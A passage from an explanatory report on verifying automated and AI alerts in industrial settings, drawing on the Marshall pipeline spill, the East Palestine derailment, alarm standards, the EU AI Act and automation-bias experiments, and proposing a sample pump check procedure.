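The pipeline spill at Marshall, Michigan, is the most useful of the four cases for anyone who receives alerts, because the control room had plenty of warnings and staff discussed them repeatedly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the spill in detail in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Enbridge, a Canadian company, owned the pipeline and controlled it from Edmonton. The pipeline broke on July 25, 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown.

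| Time | In the control room | Near the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | Three alarms appear almost at once | The pipe breaks and oil flows into a wetland |
| 6:03–6:05 p.m. | A severe leak alarm appears, and an analyst explains it as column separation | |
| 9:25 p.m. | The line stays shut, with zero pressure at Marshall | A resident reports a strong smell of gas or crude oil to the emergency services |
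| 10:54 p.m. | | Firefighters leave without finding the source |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | Staff restart the line, receive more leak alarms and stop it | More oil escapes |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | Staff restart the line again, with the same result | More oil escapes |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk the line, and a regional manager advises against it | |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas-utility worker phones to report oil | |

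Column separation is a pocket of vapour that forms where oil does not completely fill a pipeline. Like a leak, it can cause low pressure and a mismatch between the amounts of oil entering and leaving. It was a reasonable explanation at first, since stopping the pumps had just disturbed the pressure. But vapour pockets usually form where the height of the pipe changes, and the land around Marshall was fairly flat, so staff could have noticed a weakness in the explanation.

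The leak alarm soon cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying even though the pipe was damaged. As with the aircraft repairs, a warning can disappear without anyone having found its cause.

#### A test with a time limit

Restarting the line could show whether the trouble was a vapour pocket or a broken pipe. Pumping in more oil should have filled a vapour pocket and restored the pressure, but the pressure would have stayed low if the pipe had broken. The test was dangerous because it would pump oil out of any break.

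To limit this danger, Enbridge already required staff to shut the line down if they could not restore the column within ten minutes. The Tyee's *Marking 20 years* (2012) quotes the NTSB on the origin of the rule. In 1991, Enbridge staff in Edmonton blamed alarms from another pipeline on column separation and instrument error, and they kept pumping into a broken pipe in Minnesota for more than an hour. That spill released 1.7 million gallons.

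In 2010, the first restart lasted almost an hour. After ten minutes, the operator reported that the pressure was still very low, and a shift lead and the analyst told him to continue. Another operator pointed to a draft procedure that allowed more time, and a second shift lead estimated that the line would need about 20 minutes to fill. The pressure downstream of the Marshall pumping station never went above 3 psi, compared with 486 psi just before the break.

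The oil volumes were even stronger evidence. At about 5 a.m., the operator reported that oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the other end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. At that rate, the 20 minutes in the shift lead's estimate would have accounted for about 132,000 gallons, while an hour's pumping could have left more than 300,000 gallons unexplained. The true gap was probably smaller because the operator had added pumps gradually.

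Staff stopped the line, but the analyst said that the missing oil was filling a severe vapour pocket and that the leak alarm was "false". An on-call supervisor said they could either call it a leak or call it column separation and try again. They chose to try again, although they could have kept the line shut and sent someone to look without first deciding which diagnosis was right.

By then, column separation seemed to explain every result. Staff took a leak alarm as a sign of it, low pressure as a sign of a lot of it, and missing oil as a sign of even more. The restart would have been a real test only if they had decided beforehand which result would prove them wrong, and then accepted that result. The ten-minute rule had already specified one, but staff overrode it.

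Following the rule would have made the spill much smaller. The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the total spill. Without them, about 160,000 gallons would have escaped. Two ten-minute attempts would have added about 132,000 gallons at the flow rate the operator reported.

#### Evidence from people at the pipeline

Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and the break was 0.6 miles from the pumping station. Within 24 minutes of a call from a gas-utility worker, an Enbridge employee from that shop confirmed that there was oil on the ground. An employee who had not been told where to look might have taken longer, but the line had been shut for ten hours before the first restart.

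Residents had also provided independent evidence. The first emergency call came more than six hours before the first restart, and it mentioned crude oil. The regional manager who advised against a line walk argued, "We haven't had any phone calls." People had been phoning the emergency services, but nobody had told the control room. A lack of reports is useful evidence only if reports would have reached the person relying on it.

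The firefighters' check failed for another reason. They searched several industrial sites with a combustible-gas indicator and detected nothing. According to the NTSB, the instrument would probably not have detected the oil unless held very close to it. When people kept calling about the smell, the dispatcher told them the fire department had already investigated. The weak check had ended the search, as a technician's "no fault found" entry can when the thermometer is too coarse to detect the fault.

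#### Doubts that did not stop the pumps

Several people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the operator said that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." After the second, he told the terminal operator at Sarnia that "something about this feels wrong". The terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it.

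The shift change brought in some new people, but the incoming team also included the analyst who had first blamed column separation and the supervisor who had advised the second restart, so the review was not completely new. One operator on that team looked at the stored data from the previous evening, which had been available all night. He noticed the large drop in pressure during the shutdown and reported it, which led to the question about walking the line. Staff had to pass on information at shift changes, but Enbridge did not require a written record, and one shift lead said he had not heard about the original leak alarm.

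The software also had a real problem. A closed valve station had cut off some of its live pressure readings, and the analyst realised during the first restart that the settings were wrong. This was a good reason to doubt the alarms, but not to conclude that the pipeline was sound. When software is unreliable in a particular operating condition, staff need evidence from another source.

Oil & Gas Journal reports that NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, criticised staff for failing to follow their own shutdown procedures through three shifts. NTSB also found that training in the control centre was inadequate. In a letter to Enbridge, it said its investigation had led to 19 new recommendations: six for Enbridge, eight for the federal pipeline regulator, and the rest for the Secretary of Transportation and for industry and emergency-service bodies. The earlier spill had already produced a sensible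 rule, so another rule would not have been enough unless someone enforced it when colleagues offered a plausible reason to continue.

### East Palestine: a stop signal that came too late

Railways use trackside sensors called hot-box detectors to measure the temperature of wheel bearings as a train passes. A failing bearing usually gets hotter, so a high reading is a signal for the crew to stop and inspect it. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) describes the readings from a Norfolk Southern freight train that derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023.

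The train that derailed at East Palestine passed ten detectors before it reached the one there. At the first nine, the bearing that later failed was between 21°F and 44°F warmer than the surrounding air. The tenth detector, at Salem, recorded a higher temperature, but not high enough to stop the train. The East Palestine detector, about 19 miles farther on, set off the alarm for a stop and inspection, but by then the bearing was too badly damaged for stopping to prevent the derailment.

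At 45 miles an hour, a train covers 19 miles in about 25 minutes. In that time, the crew could have obtained independent evidence only by stopping and looking at the bearing. A technician can take a reading from the example pump while it runs, but a train crew has to take the protective step, stopping the train, before it can make the check.

The railway's control staff could have compared the Salem reading with the earlier ones without stopping the train. Nine readings within a 23°F range give a rough idea of what was normal for this bearing, and a clear rise above them was a warning even if it stayed below the fixed limit. A machine-learning detector could flag this kind of change. But one bearing's history is not enough to calculate how often other bearings warm up for harmless reasons, or how many needless stops a rule based on such rises would cause.

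A second trackside reading would also have been less independent than it seems. Heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside, where a detector can measure it (Fortune, 2024). Two detectors of the same type share this delay even if both are well calibrated, so two cool readings may mean only that the heat has not reached the surface yet.

The NTSB called for more research and for rules on these detectors, because no federal standard covered where to place them or when they should sound an alarm. The six largest railways promised to space them an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the surrounding temperature. Fortune judged that neither change would probably have prevented this derailment. At 45 miles an hour, cutting the spacing from 19 miles to 15 would have given the next reading only about five minutes sooner, and the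 Salem reading was below the new limit.

### When to check first and when to act first

The lessons from these accidents seem to conflict. At Three Mile Island and Texas City, operators relied on a single indication and should have checked it against others. At Marshall and East Palestine, staff allowed the damage to grow by waiting for stronger evidence, and should have acted before they were sure.

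The conflict is easier to resolve by considering what each action would do if the diagnosis were wrong. Reducing the emergency water at Three Mile Island removed protection from the reactor, so the operators first needed good evidence that the reactor had enough water. Restarting the pumps at Marshall could feed a leak, so staff needed good evidence that the pipe was intact. Keeping the line shut required much less evidence because, if the pipe was sound, the main consequence was a delay.

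Each accident had at least one protective step that staff could have taken without knowing exactly what was wrong:

| Accident | What staff assumed | Possible protective step | Cost if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The relief valve had closed | Close the block valve | The relief valve could not release pressure until someone reopened the line |
| Texas City | The tower was not overfilling | Stop the feed | Lost production and a later start-up |
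| Marshall | A vapour pocket had caused the alarms | Keep the line shut | Late deliveries |
| East Palestine | The bearing was safe to run | Stop the train and inspect it | Delays to this train and others |

Most of these are provisional actions like those considered for the fast-failure pump. They have drawbacks, and in some plants the protective step brings dangers of its own. Engineers therefore need to work out in advance which state is safest for each machine, since operators may have little time to do so during an emergency.

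NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation for Marshall. Enbridge reported $13.2 million in lost revenue, and the line was out of service until September, at least 37 days, so each day's delay cost at most about $360,000 if the loss was spread evenly. The company said the response and clean-up cost about $767 million. If the restarts caused only half of that, the threshold *K*/(*K* + *L*) is $0.36 million/($0.36 million + $383.5 million), or about 0.1%. On these figures, waiting a day for an inspection was worthwhile if the chance of a broken pipe was greater than about one in 1,000.

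Nobody in the control room knew that a spill would cost so much, and another spill might have cost far less. But even if the restarts had caused only $38 million of damage, the threshold would have been about 1%. By the end of the first restart, there was almost no pressure and a large volume of oil was unaccounted for, so it is hard to believe that the chance of a break was below 1%.

### Hindsight and missing successes

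Anyone reading the Marshall timeline already knows the pipe broke, so the important signs stand out. The operator on duty at the time was also responsible for three other pipelines, and the alarms appeared during a shutdown that was already changing the pressure. A fair judgement of his decision has to take into account what he could see at the time and how often similar alarms had been harmless.

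One accident report cannot establish that frequency. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 500 episodes with signs like those at Marshall is a real break. Staff who always blame column separation will be right 499 times out of 500 and will conclude from experience that they are good at diagnosis. Investigators will examine the remaining case and find that staff ignored a leak. Both groups would be correct about the cases they had seen. Always blaming column separation would still be a bad policy at the costs calculated above, because one in 500 is twice the threshold below which waiting is justified.

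Hindsight can also give too much weight to a memorable mistake. The refusal to send someone to walk the Marshall line added little to the amount of oil pumped out. The pumps had stopped more than two hours earlier, and the gas-utility worker phoned an hour after the refusal, before staff could restart the line a third time. Finding the leak sooner might have limited the spread of the oil, but an inspection before the first restart could have prevented about four-fifths of the spill.

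A more basic limit is that there is usually no public investigation when a check prevents an accident. For example, a refinery worker may read a clean sight glass, see that the level is too high and stop the feed, or a train crew may find a hot bearing in time. Four accidents therefore cannot show what share of checks fail, or whether people usually check too little. They also leave out most of the needless stops that a more cautious policy would cause, which an engineer would have to count before changing a threshold.

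Investigations are better evidence of how a check can fail than of how often checks fail. The Texas City accident alone shows that three level devices can be useless at the same time even if they fail in different ways. To find out how common such failures are, a company would have to record ordinary events as well. A pipeline operator could log every alarm that staff attribute to column separation, how long the pressure took to recover, and whether anyone inspected the line. After a few years, the operator could count how often this harmless explanation had been right and how often nobody had tested it.

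## What guidance, standards and law ask for

Enbridge had a sensible rule for restarting its pipeline, but staff at Marshall overrode it. A plant can also follow a rule and gain little if the rule requires only a weak check. Government advice, engineering standards and laws are good evidence of what experts recommend and what a company must do, but they do not prove that a practice catches faults.

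### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives companies direct advice on checking a model's output. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the guidance with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

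The agencies advise companies to train staff to validate AI output with "alternative sensors (e.g., human senses, vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings)" and to know what to do if it is invalid. Companies should also write clear procedures for normal operation, interventions and incidents.

The agencies' wording would allow the alternative sensor to be one that already feeds the model, such as a vibration sensor, but that sensor could repeat the error that caused the alert. A company that follows this advice should also require a sensor that the model doesn't use.

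They also want operators to know how often a system gives false positives and false negatives, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. For the pump fleet, the comparison is 995 false alerts to 90 true ones, or about 11 to one. A supplier who quotes only the model's 5% false-alarm rate has not given operators enough information to work out that ratio.

For AI systems that change how equipment runs, the agencies recommend points at which a person has to step in, based on safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors or a change in the equipment's state. For instance, if a model could raise the example pump's speed, a separate temperature sensor could block further increases once the temperature passed a set value, until an operator approved them. For systems that only make recommendations, the agencies suggest handling the output through the plant's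 existing process for approving changes.

The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can produce plausible but false information. A language model could still summarise the pump's repair history for an engineer, but a person should decide whether the pump is safe to run.

The agencies encourage operators to ask for clear documentation of how a model reached its output, and they encourage companies to try tools that make models easier to understand. But they note that these tools exist mainly to help developers, and they call it an open question whether the techniques are adequate for industrial equipment.

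The guidance describes a hypothetical company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires few false alarms and enough context with each alert to act on it. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example omits the risk of a missed failure, which could cost far more, and its measures of success include neither a hit rate nor a PPV. A company that copies this example should add all three.

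In case the model itself goes wrong, the agencies say companies should set performance limits below which the plant returns to a system without AI, and suppliers should tell customers if they discover that a product can give improper advice. The agencies also recommend logging the model's inputs and outputs with the time of each, which would let an engineer reconstruct an alert months later.

All of this guidance is voluntary. BP, several cybersecurity suppliers and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it, so it draws on industrial experience, but its short reference list contains no experiments on checking alerts.

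### What the alarm standards require

ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, its international counterpart, cover alarms in process plants. exida's *Alarm Management* explains that, under these standards, an alarm must be visible or audible to the operator, be aimed at the operator, indicate a malfunction or other abnormal condition, and require a timely response. A message for an engineer or maintenance technician is not an alarm under this definition.

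The example pump's alert goes to an engineer, so it falls outside the definition. If the company also put it on the control-room alarm list, the operator would need something definite to do about it, and "Inboard bearing, probable wear" gives no instruction. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a US government bulletin, describes an alarm as an intentional interruption and notes that an operator's capacity to respond is limited. With about 11 false alerts for every true one, the alert would usually interrupt the operator needlessly.

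Before adding an alarm, a plant reviews it in a process the standards call rationalization. Operations, maintenance and safety staff ask whether the alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether it needs an operator's action, and whether another alarm already covers the same condition. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, they then record details including the reason for the alarm, the consequence of the problem, the expected action and the time available to respond.

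Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* includes "confirmation" in this record, along with the cause and the corrective action. The confirmation entry is the natural place to write down how an operator can tell whether the alarm is true. An ISA technical report's summary of the same step lists the alarm's type, setpoint, cause, consequence and operator action, but not confirmation. A plant could therefore complete everything in that summary and still leave its operators without a way to check the alarm.

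Removing duplicate alarms reduces the load on operators, but it can also remove a useful comparison. When two level alarms come from separate instruments, comparing them can help reveal that one instrument has failed. The plant can delete the second alarm but keep the second measurement on the screen.

The standards also endorse alarm response procedures, which exida describes as guidance for responding to each alarm. The same format would suit a model's alerts, though the standards don't require it for messages to engineers.

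No law makes ISA-18.2 compulsory everywhere, but ignoring it can be risky. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), regulators and insurers treat it as generally accepted good engineering practice, which makes it the expected minimum. Siemens has an interest in making this claim because it sells automation systems. A plant should check which edition of the standard is current, because the American National Standards Institute's online store marks the 2016 edition, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, as historical.

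### How much credit an operator's response earns

Process-safety engineers have to estimate how far an operator's response reduces the risk of an accident. A common method is layer of protection analysis, which treats each safeguard as a layer that sometimes fails. If a dangerous event begins *F*₀ times a year and the layers fail with probabilities *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the accident frequency is

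*F* = *F*₀ × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years, the operator fails to stop it one time in ten, and an automatic trip fails one time in 100. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the engineer should not count an alarm and a trip that share a sensor as two layers.

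Engineers commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, however capable the operator is. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, lets engineers claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from protection that relies on the ordinary control system, which produces many alarms.

Even this credit usually has conditions:

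- The alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure started the event, or on another layer that the engineer has already counted.
- The operator must have a clear written action and have practised it.
- The operator must be able to carry out the action during the emergency, without walking into the danger.
- There must be enough time to notice the alarm, decide and act before harm occurs.
- Staff must test the alarm and the response regularly.

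The time condition matters most for a check. Suppose the fast-failure pump's bearing would seize 30 minutes after the alert. The operator needs five minutes to notice the alert, the technician needs 20 to reach the pump and five to measure it, and stopping it takes two. A response that includes the check therefore takes 32 minutes, which is too late to qualify for credit. Stopping the pump without a check takes seven minutes and could qualify for some.

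An advisory alert from a model would probably not earn the full tenfold credit anyway. The pump model and the technician's check together detect only 81% of worn bearings, so nearly one in five would be missed even if the operator responded correctly to every alert. The model can still save the company a lot of money, but a safety calculation should rely on the trip and other proven protection.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

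The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one at work. A company that builds a model for its own pumps is usually both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, is not limited to high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what staff already know and where they will use the system, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises companies to keep records of the measures they take.

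Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems and mainly concerns their design. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system's output.

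Article 26 covers the company that uses a high-risk system. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents;
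- keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The July amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, and neither article explicitly requires a field reading. The Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as faces.

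A company could still use Article 26 to argue for a good checking procedure, because an engineer with no time, no instrument and no authority to reject an alert arguably lacks the "support" or "authority" to oversee a model. A court might require less.

### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

An industrial system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. Oil refineries and chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, but some of their equipment may fall under the product laws.

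The amended definition of "safety component" covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help interpret this but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, before the amendment became law, and took comments until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*.

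The European Commission also gives examples similar to the pump. It counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component, but not a predictive-maintenance system that is only one precaution among several, because the infrastructure can run safely without that system. It reasons similarly about a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, where the existing safety systems keep working independently of the tool.

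Another example is a system that warns a grid control centre about likely outages. The Commission considers this not high-risk, partly because a wrong warning would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning covers false alerts but not missed outages, and operators who come to rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble when they receive no warning. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that, elsewhere in the draft, false negatives can make a system a safety component if they endanger people or property. It adds that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

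The example pump serves a power station, so it may well be in a listed sector. But its model is only advisory, and the fixed alarm and the trip work without it, so on the Commission's reasoning the model is probably not high-risk. That could change if the company removed the trip or relied on the model to protect people working near the pump. Stopping the regular vibration rounds would also weaken the argument that the model is only one precaution among several.

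Under the amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Read literally, the amendment means that even Article 4 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery rules that reflect several parts of the Act. The amendment lists Article 14 among these parts, but not Article 26. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, points out that the existing health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full in the meantime.

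### Dates and legal status

Articles 14 and 26 will apply to high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk systems under the product laws from 2 August 2028. The new machinery requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear from the wording whether routine retraining, which many industrial models need, counts as a significant change.

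For a company running the example model at an EU power station in October 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027, but only if the model is high-risk |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding, but useful for judging whether the model is high-risk |
| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary |
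| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Voluntary unless a regulator, insurer or contract requires them |
| IEC 61511 | The same, and relevant mainly to the trip |

Existing laws on workplace and machinery safety bind the company as well, whether or not it uses AI.

### A one-page check procedure for the pump

None of these texts gives a procedure that a technician could follow at the pump. The procedure below is for the slow-failure version and assumes that an identical pump is running beside the suspect one and that a standby pump is available. All of its numerical limits are inferences or invented examples, and a plant would have to replace them with values from its own records and the manufacturer.

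| Item | Instruction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Start when the model flags the inboard bearing. If a fixed alarm sounds or the pump trips, follow that procedure instead. | Inference |
| Time limit | The engineer checks the operating log within one hour. The technician finishes the readings within 24 hours. | Chemical Processing for setting a response time, inference for the figures |
| Provisional action | Make the standby pump ready and watch the trend. Switch pumps if the sensor reaches 60 °C or rises 3 °C in an hour. | Inference |
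| Reading 1: senses | From a safe distance, look, listen and smell. Limit: any smoke, burning smell or grinding. Switch pumps at once. | CISA and ASD's ACSC for using senses, inference for the limit |
| Reading 2: temperature | Use one handheld thermometer on both pumps, at the same marked point. Limit: 5.5 °C above the other pump. | CISA and ASD's ACSC for the type of reading, inference for the limit |
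| Reading 3: vibration | Use a handheld meter at the marked points. Limit: 50% above the last healthy reading at a similar load. | Agarwal and colleagues for marked points, inference for the limit |
| Reading 4: oil | Check the level and take a sample. Limit: level below the mark, or metal in the oil. | Inference |
| All readings within limits | Compare the installed sensor with the handheld reading. If they differ, record a sensor fault and recalibrate. If they agree, look for a cause such as hot weather. Repeat the readings after a week before closing the alert. | Inference |
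| Readings disagree | Treat the pump as abnormal if any reading is over its limit. Switch pumps and test the motor current before opening the bearing. | Inference |
| A reading cannot be taken | Record "not checked", never "no fault found". If temperature or vibration is still missing at the time limit, switch pumps. | Inference |
| Who decides | The shift supervisor may switch pumps at any time without approval. The engineer decides on repairs and closes the alert. Only the operations manager may extend the time limit, once and in writing. | Article 26 for giving overseers authority, if the model is high-risk, otherwise inference |
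| Record | Write down the alert time, model values, each reading, instrument, place, load, names, decision and what the repair found. | CISA and ASD's ACSC for logging the model's data, inference for the rest |

The technician should take the readings before anyone changes the load, unless the pump is already in danger, and write them down before seeing the model's diagnosis. If the bearing could fail within hours, the first instruction should be to stop the pump, and the readings come afterwards.

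#### Why 24 hours

The time limit depends on the cost of waiting. If a day's delay adds €2,000 to the cost of a real fault, it adds only about €150 to the expected cost of an alert, because most alerts are false. A night call-out would probably cost more than that, so the technician can come the next day. The limit would be much shorter for a fault that grows faster.

#### Why 5.5 °C

The earlier threshold of about 3.9 °C applies when the technician compares one reading with a known expected value. Comparing two pumps involves two readings, each with a scatter of 2 °C, so their difference has a scatter of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 °C. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 5.5 °C. The check would still detect the example's 11 °C rise about 97% of the time, but it would detect a 4 °C rise only 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the single reading.

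Comparing the two pumps using the same thermometer cancels out any constant error in the thermometer and the effect of hot weather. The comparison cannot reveal a fault that both pumps share, such as blocked ventilation in the pump house, so the technician should also compare the readings with earlier ones from the same season.

#### Why one bad reading is enough

A plant could instead require two readings over their limits before acting. If it uses two independent checks, each with the same cost and error rates as before, acting when either is positive has an expected cost of about €2,700 per alert. Acting only when both are positive costs about €3,900, because it misses 19% of worn bearings instead of 1%. The either-positive rule opens more healthy pumps, and it would no longer be cheaper if needless stops were much more expensive. The procedure reduces the cost of those stops by switching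 pumps and testing the motor current before anyone opens the bearing.

#### When nobody can take the reading

If a reading is missing, the probability of wear stays at 8%. For the slow-failure pump, checking an alert costs about €13,600 less than ignoring it, so the company could spend up to that amount to make a later check possible, provided the fault got no worse in the meantime. Switching to a standby pump should normally cost much less than that, and it also takes the load off the suspect bearing.

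## What training to challenge a model should contain

A technician can follow the whole pump procedure and still trust the model's output over the thermometer. The December 2025 guidance asks companies to train staff to validate a model's output, and the most useful evidence on how to do this comes from a series of laboratory experiments in Berlin. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automatic aid detected a fault, it sounded an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the steps to fix the fault. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each one to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two other tasks at the same time.

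The researchers counted omission errors, in which a person misses a fault because the aid did not signal it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid when it is wrong. Both can result from complacency, which means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants.

### Practice with missed faults

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether it is enough to warn people that a diagnostic aid can fail. All 23 students in their analysis heard this warning and were told to cross-check the aid. About half also trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had noticed.

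The test followed on the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission errors at the first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 22% | 18% |

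These percentages come from groups of only about ten people, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute easily to chance. The difference had disappeared by the second miss, probably because the first had taught the warned-only group what the warning had not. Training lets people experience their first failure in a simulator, where nothing breaks.

The practice did not help students catch the false diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for students who followed it. But a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it.

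### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at the same laboratory in which students who received false diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no fault. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail. A course that uses only false diagnoses may therefore leave trainees unprepared for faults the aid misses.

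*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger experiment with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that students first had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid, and that the researchers warned them all to cross-check every diagnosis.

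Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail early on followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Six of 44 students made the mistake after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 made it after 20. A difference of seven students is a modest basis for designing a course, but it is in the same direction as the earlier results.

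Students who had seen the early failure also checked more than the others, at least for the two hours of the longer session. They opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept working, but they still checked almost all the readings they needed. A questionnaire about trust would therefore be a poor way to tell whether training has worked.

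In another Berlin experiment, tired people checked more. Of 16 students who received their first wrong diagnosis by day, seven followed it. Of 16 who received it after more than 20 hours awake, only one did. The tired students may have taken more care because they expected to make mistakes. But they were slower at a side task, and those with the more automated aid had more trouble when they had to work without it. The result suggests that checking depends partly on how fallible people feel, but it doesn't justify putting tired people on shift.

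### Looking without seeing

Some people check a wrong diagnosis and follow it anyway. In the first experiment that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on those readings, while the others spent about as long as when the aid was right.

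In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis:

- six had not opened all the necessary readings;
- four had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed;
- one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

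Three of the four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower flow. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

A ticked box in a plant's check form therefore shows only that a technician went to the pump. A technician who writes down the reading next to the value the diagnosis predicts is more likely to notice a difference. This remedy is an inference, since the experiments identified the problem but did not test a remedy.

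### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

This conflicts only slightly with the Berlin results, some of which come from Manzey's own later work. The experiments reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and their results match the review's finding that instructions alone do little.

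It is still uncertain whether the improvement lasts for months or carries over to experienced staff, because the Berlin participants were students tested on the day they saw the aid fail. A plant should probably give its staff this kind of practice, but it should still assume that trained people will sometimes follow a wrong model, and keep its trips and other protection.

### Evidence from professionals

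Recent studies of professionals come mostly from medicine, and they show that experience reduces the tendency to follow wrong suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

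In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Neither experiment compared people trained to challenge a model with people who weren't, so the differences may reflect years of practice or the kind of person who stays in the job.

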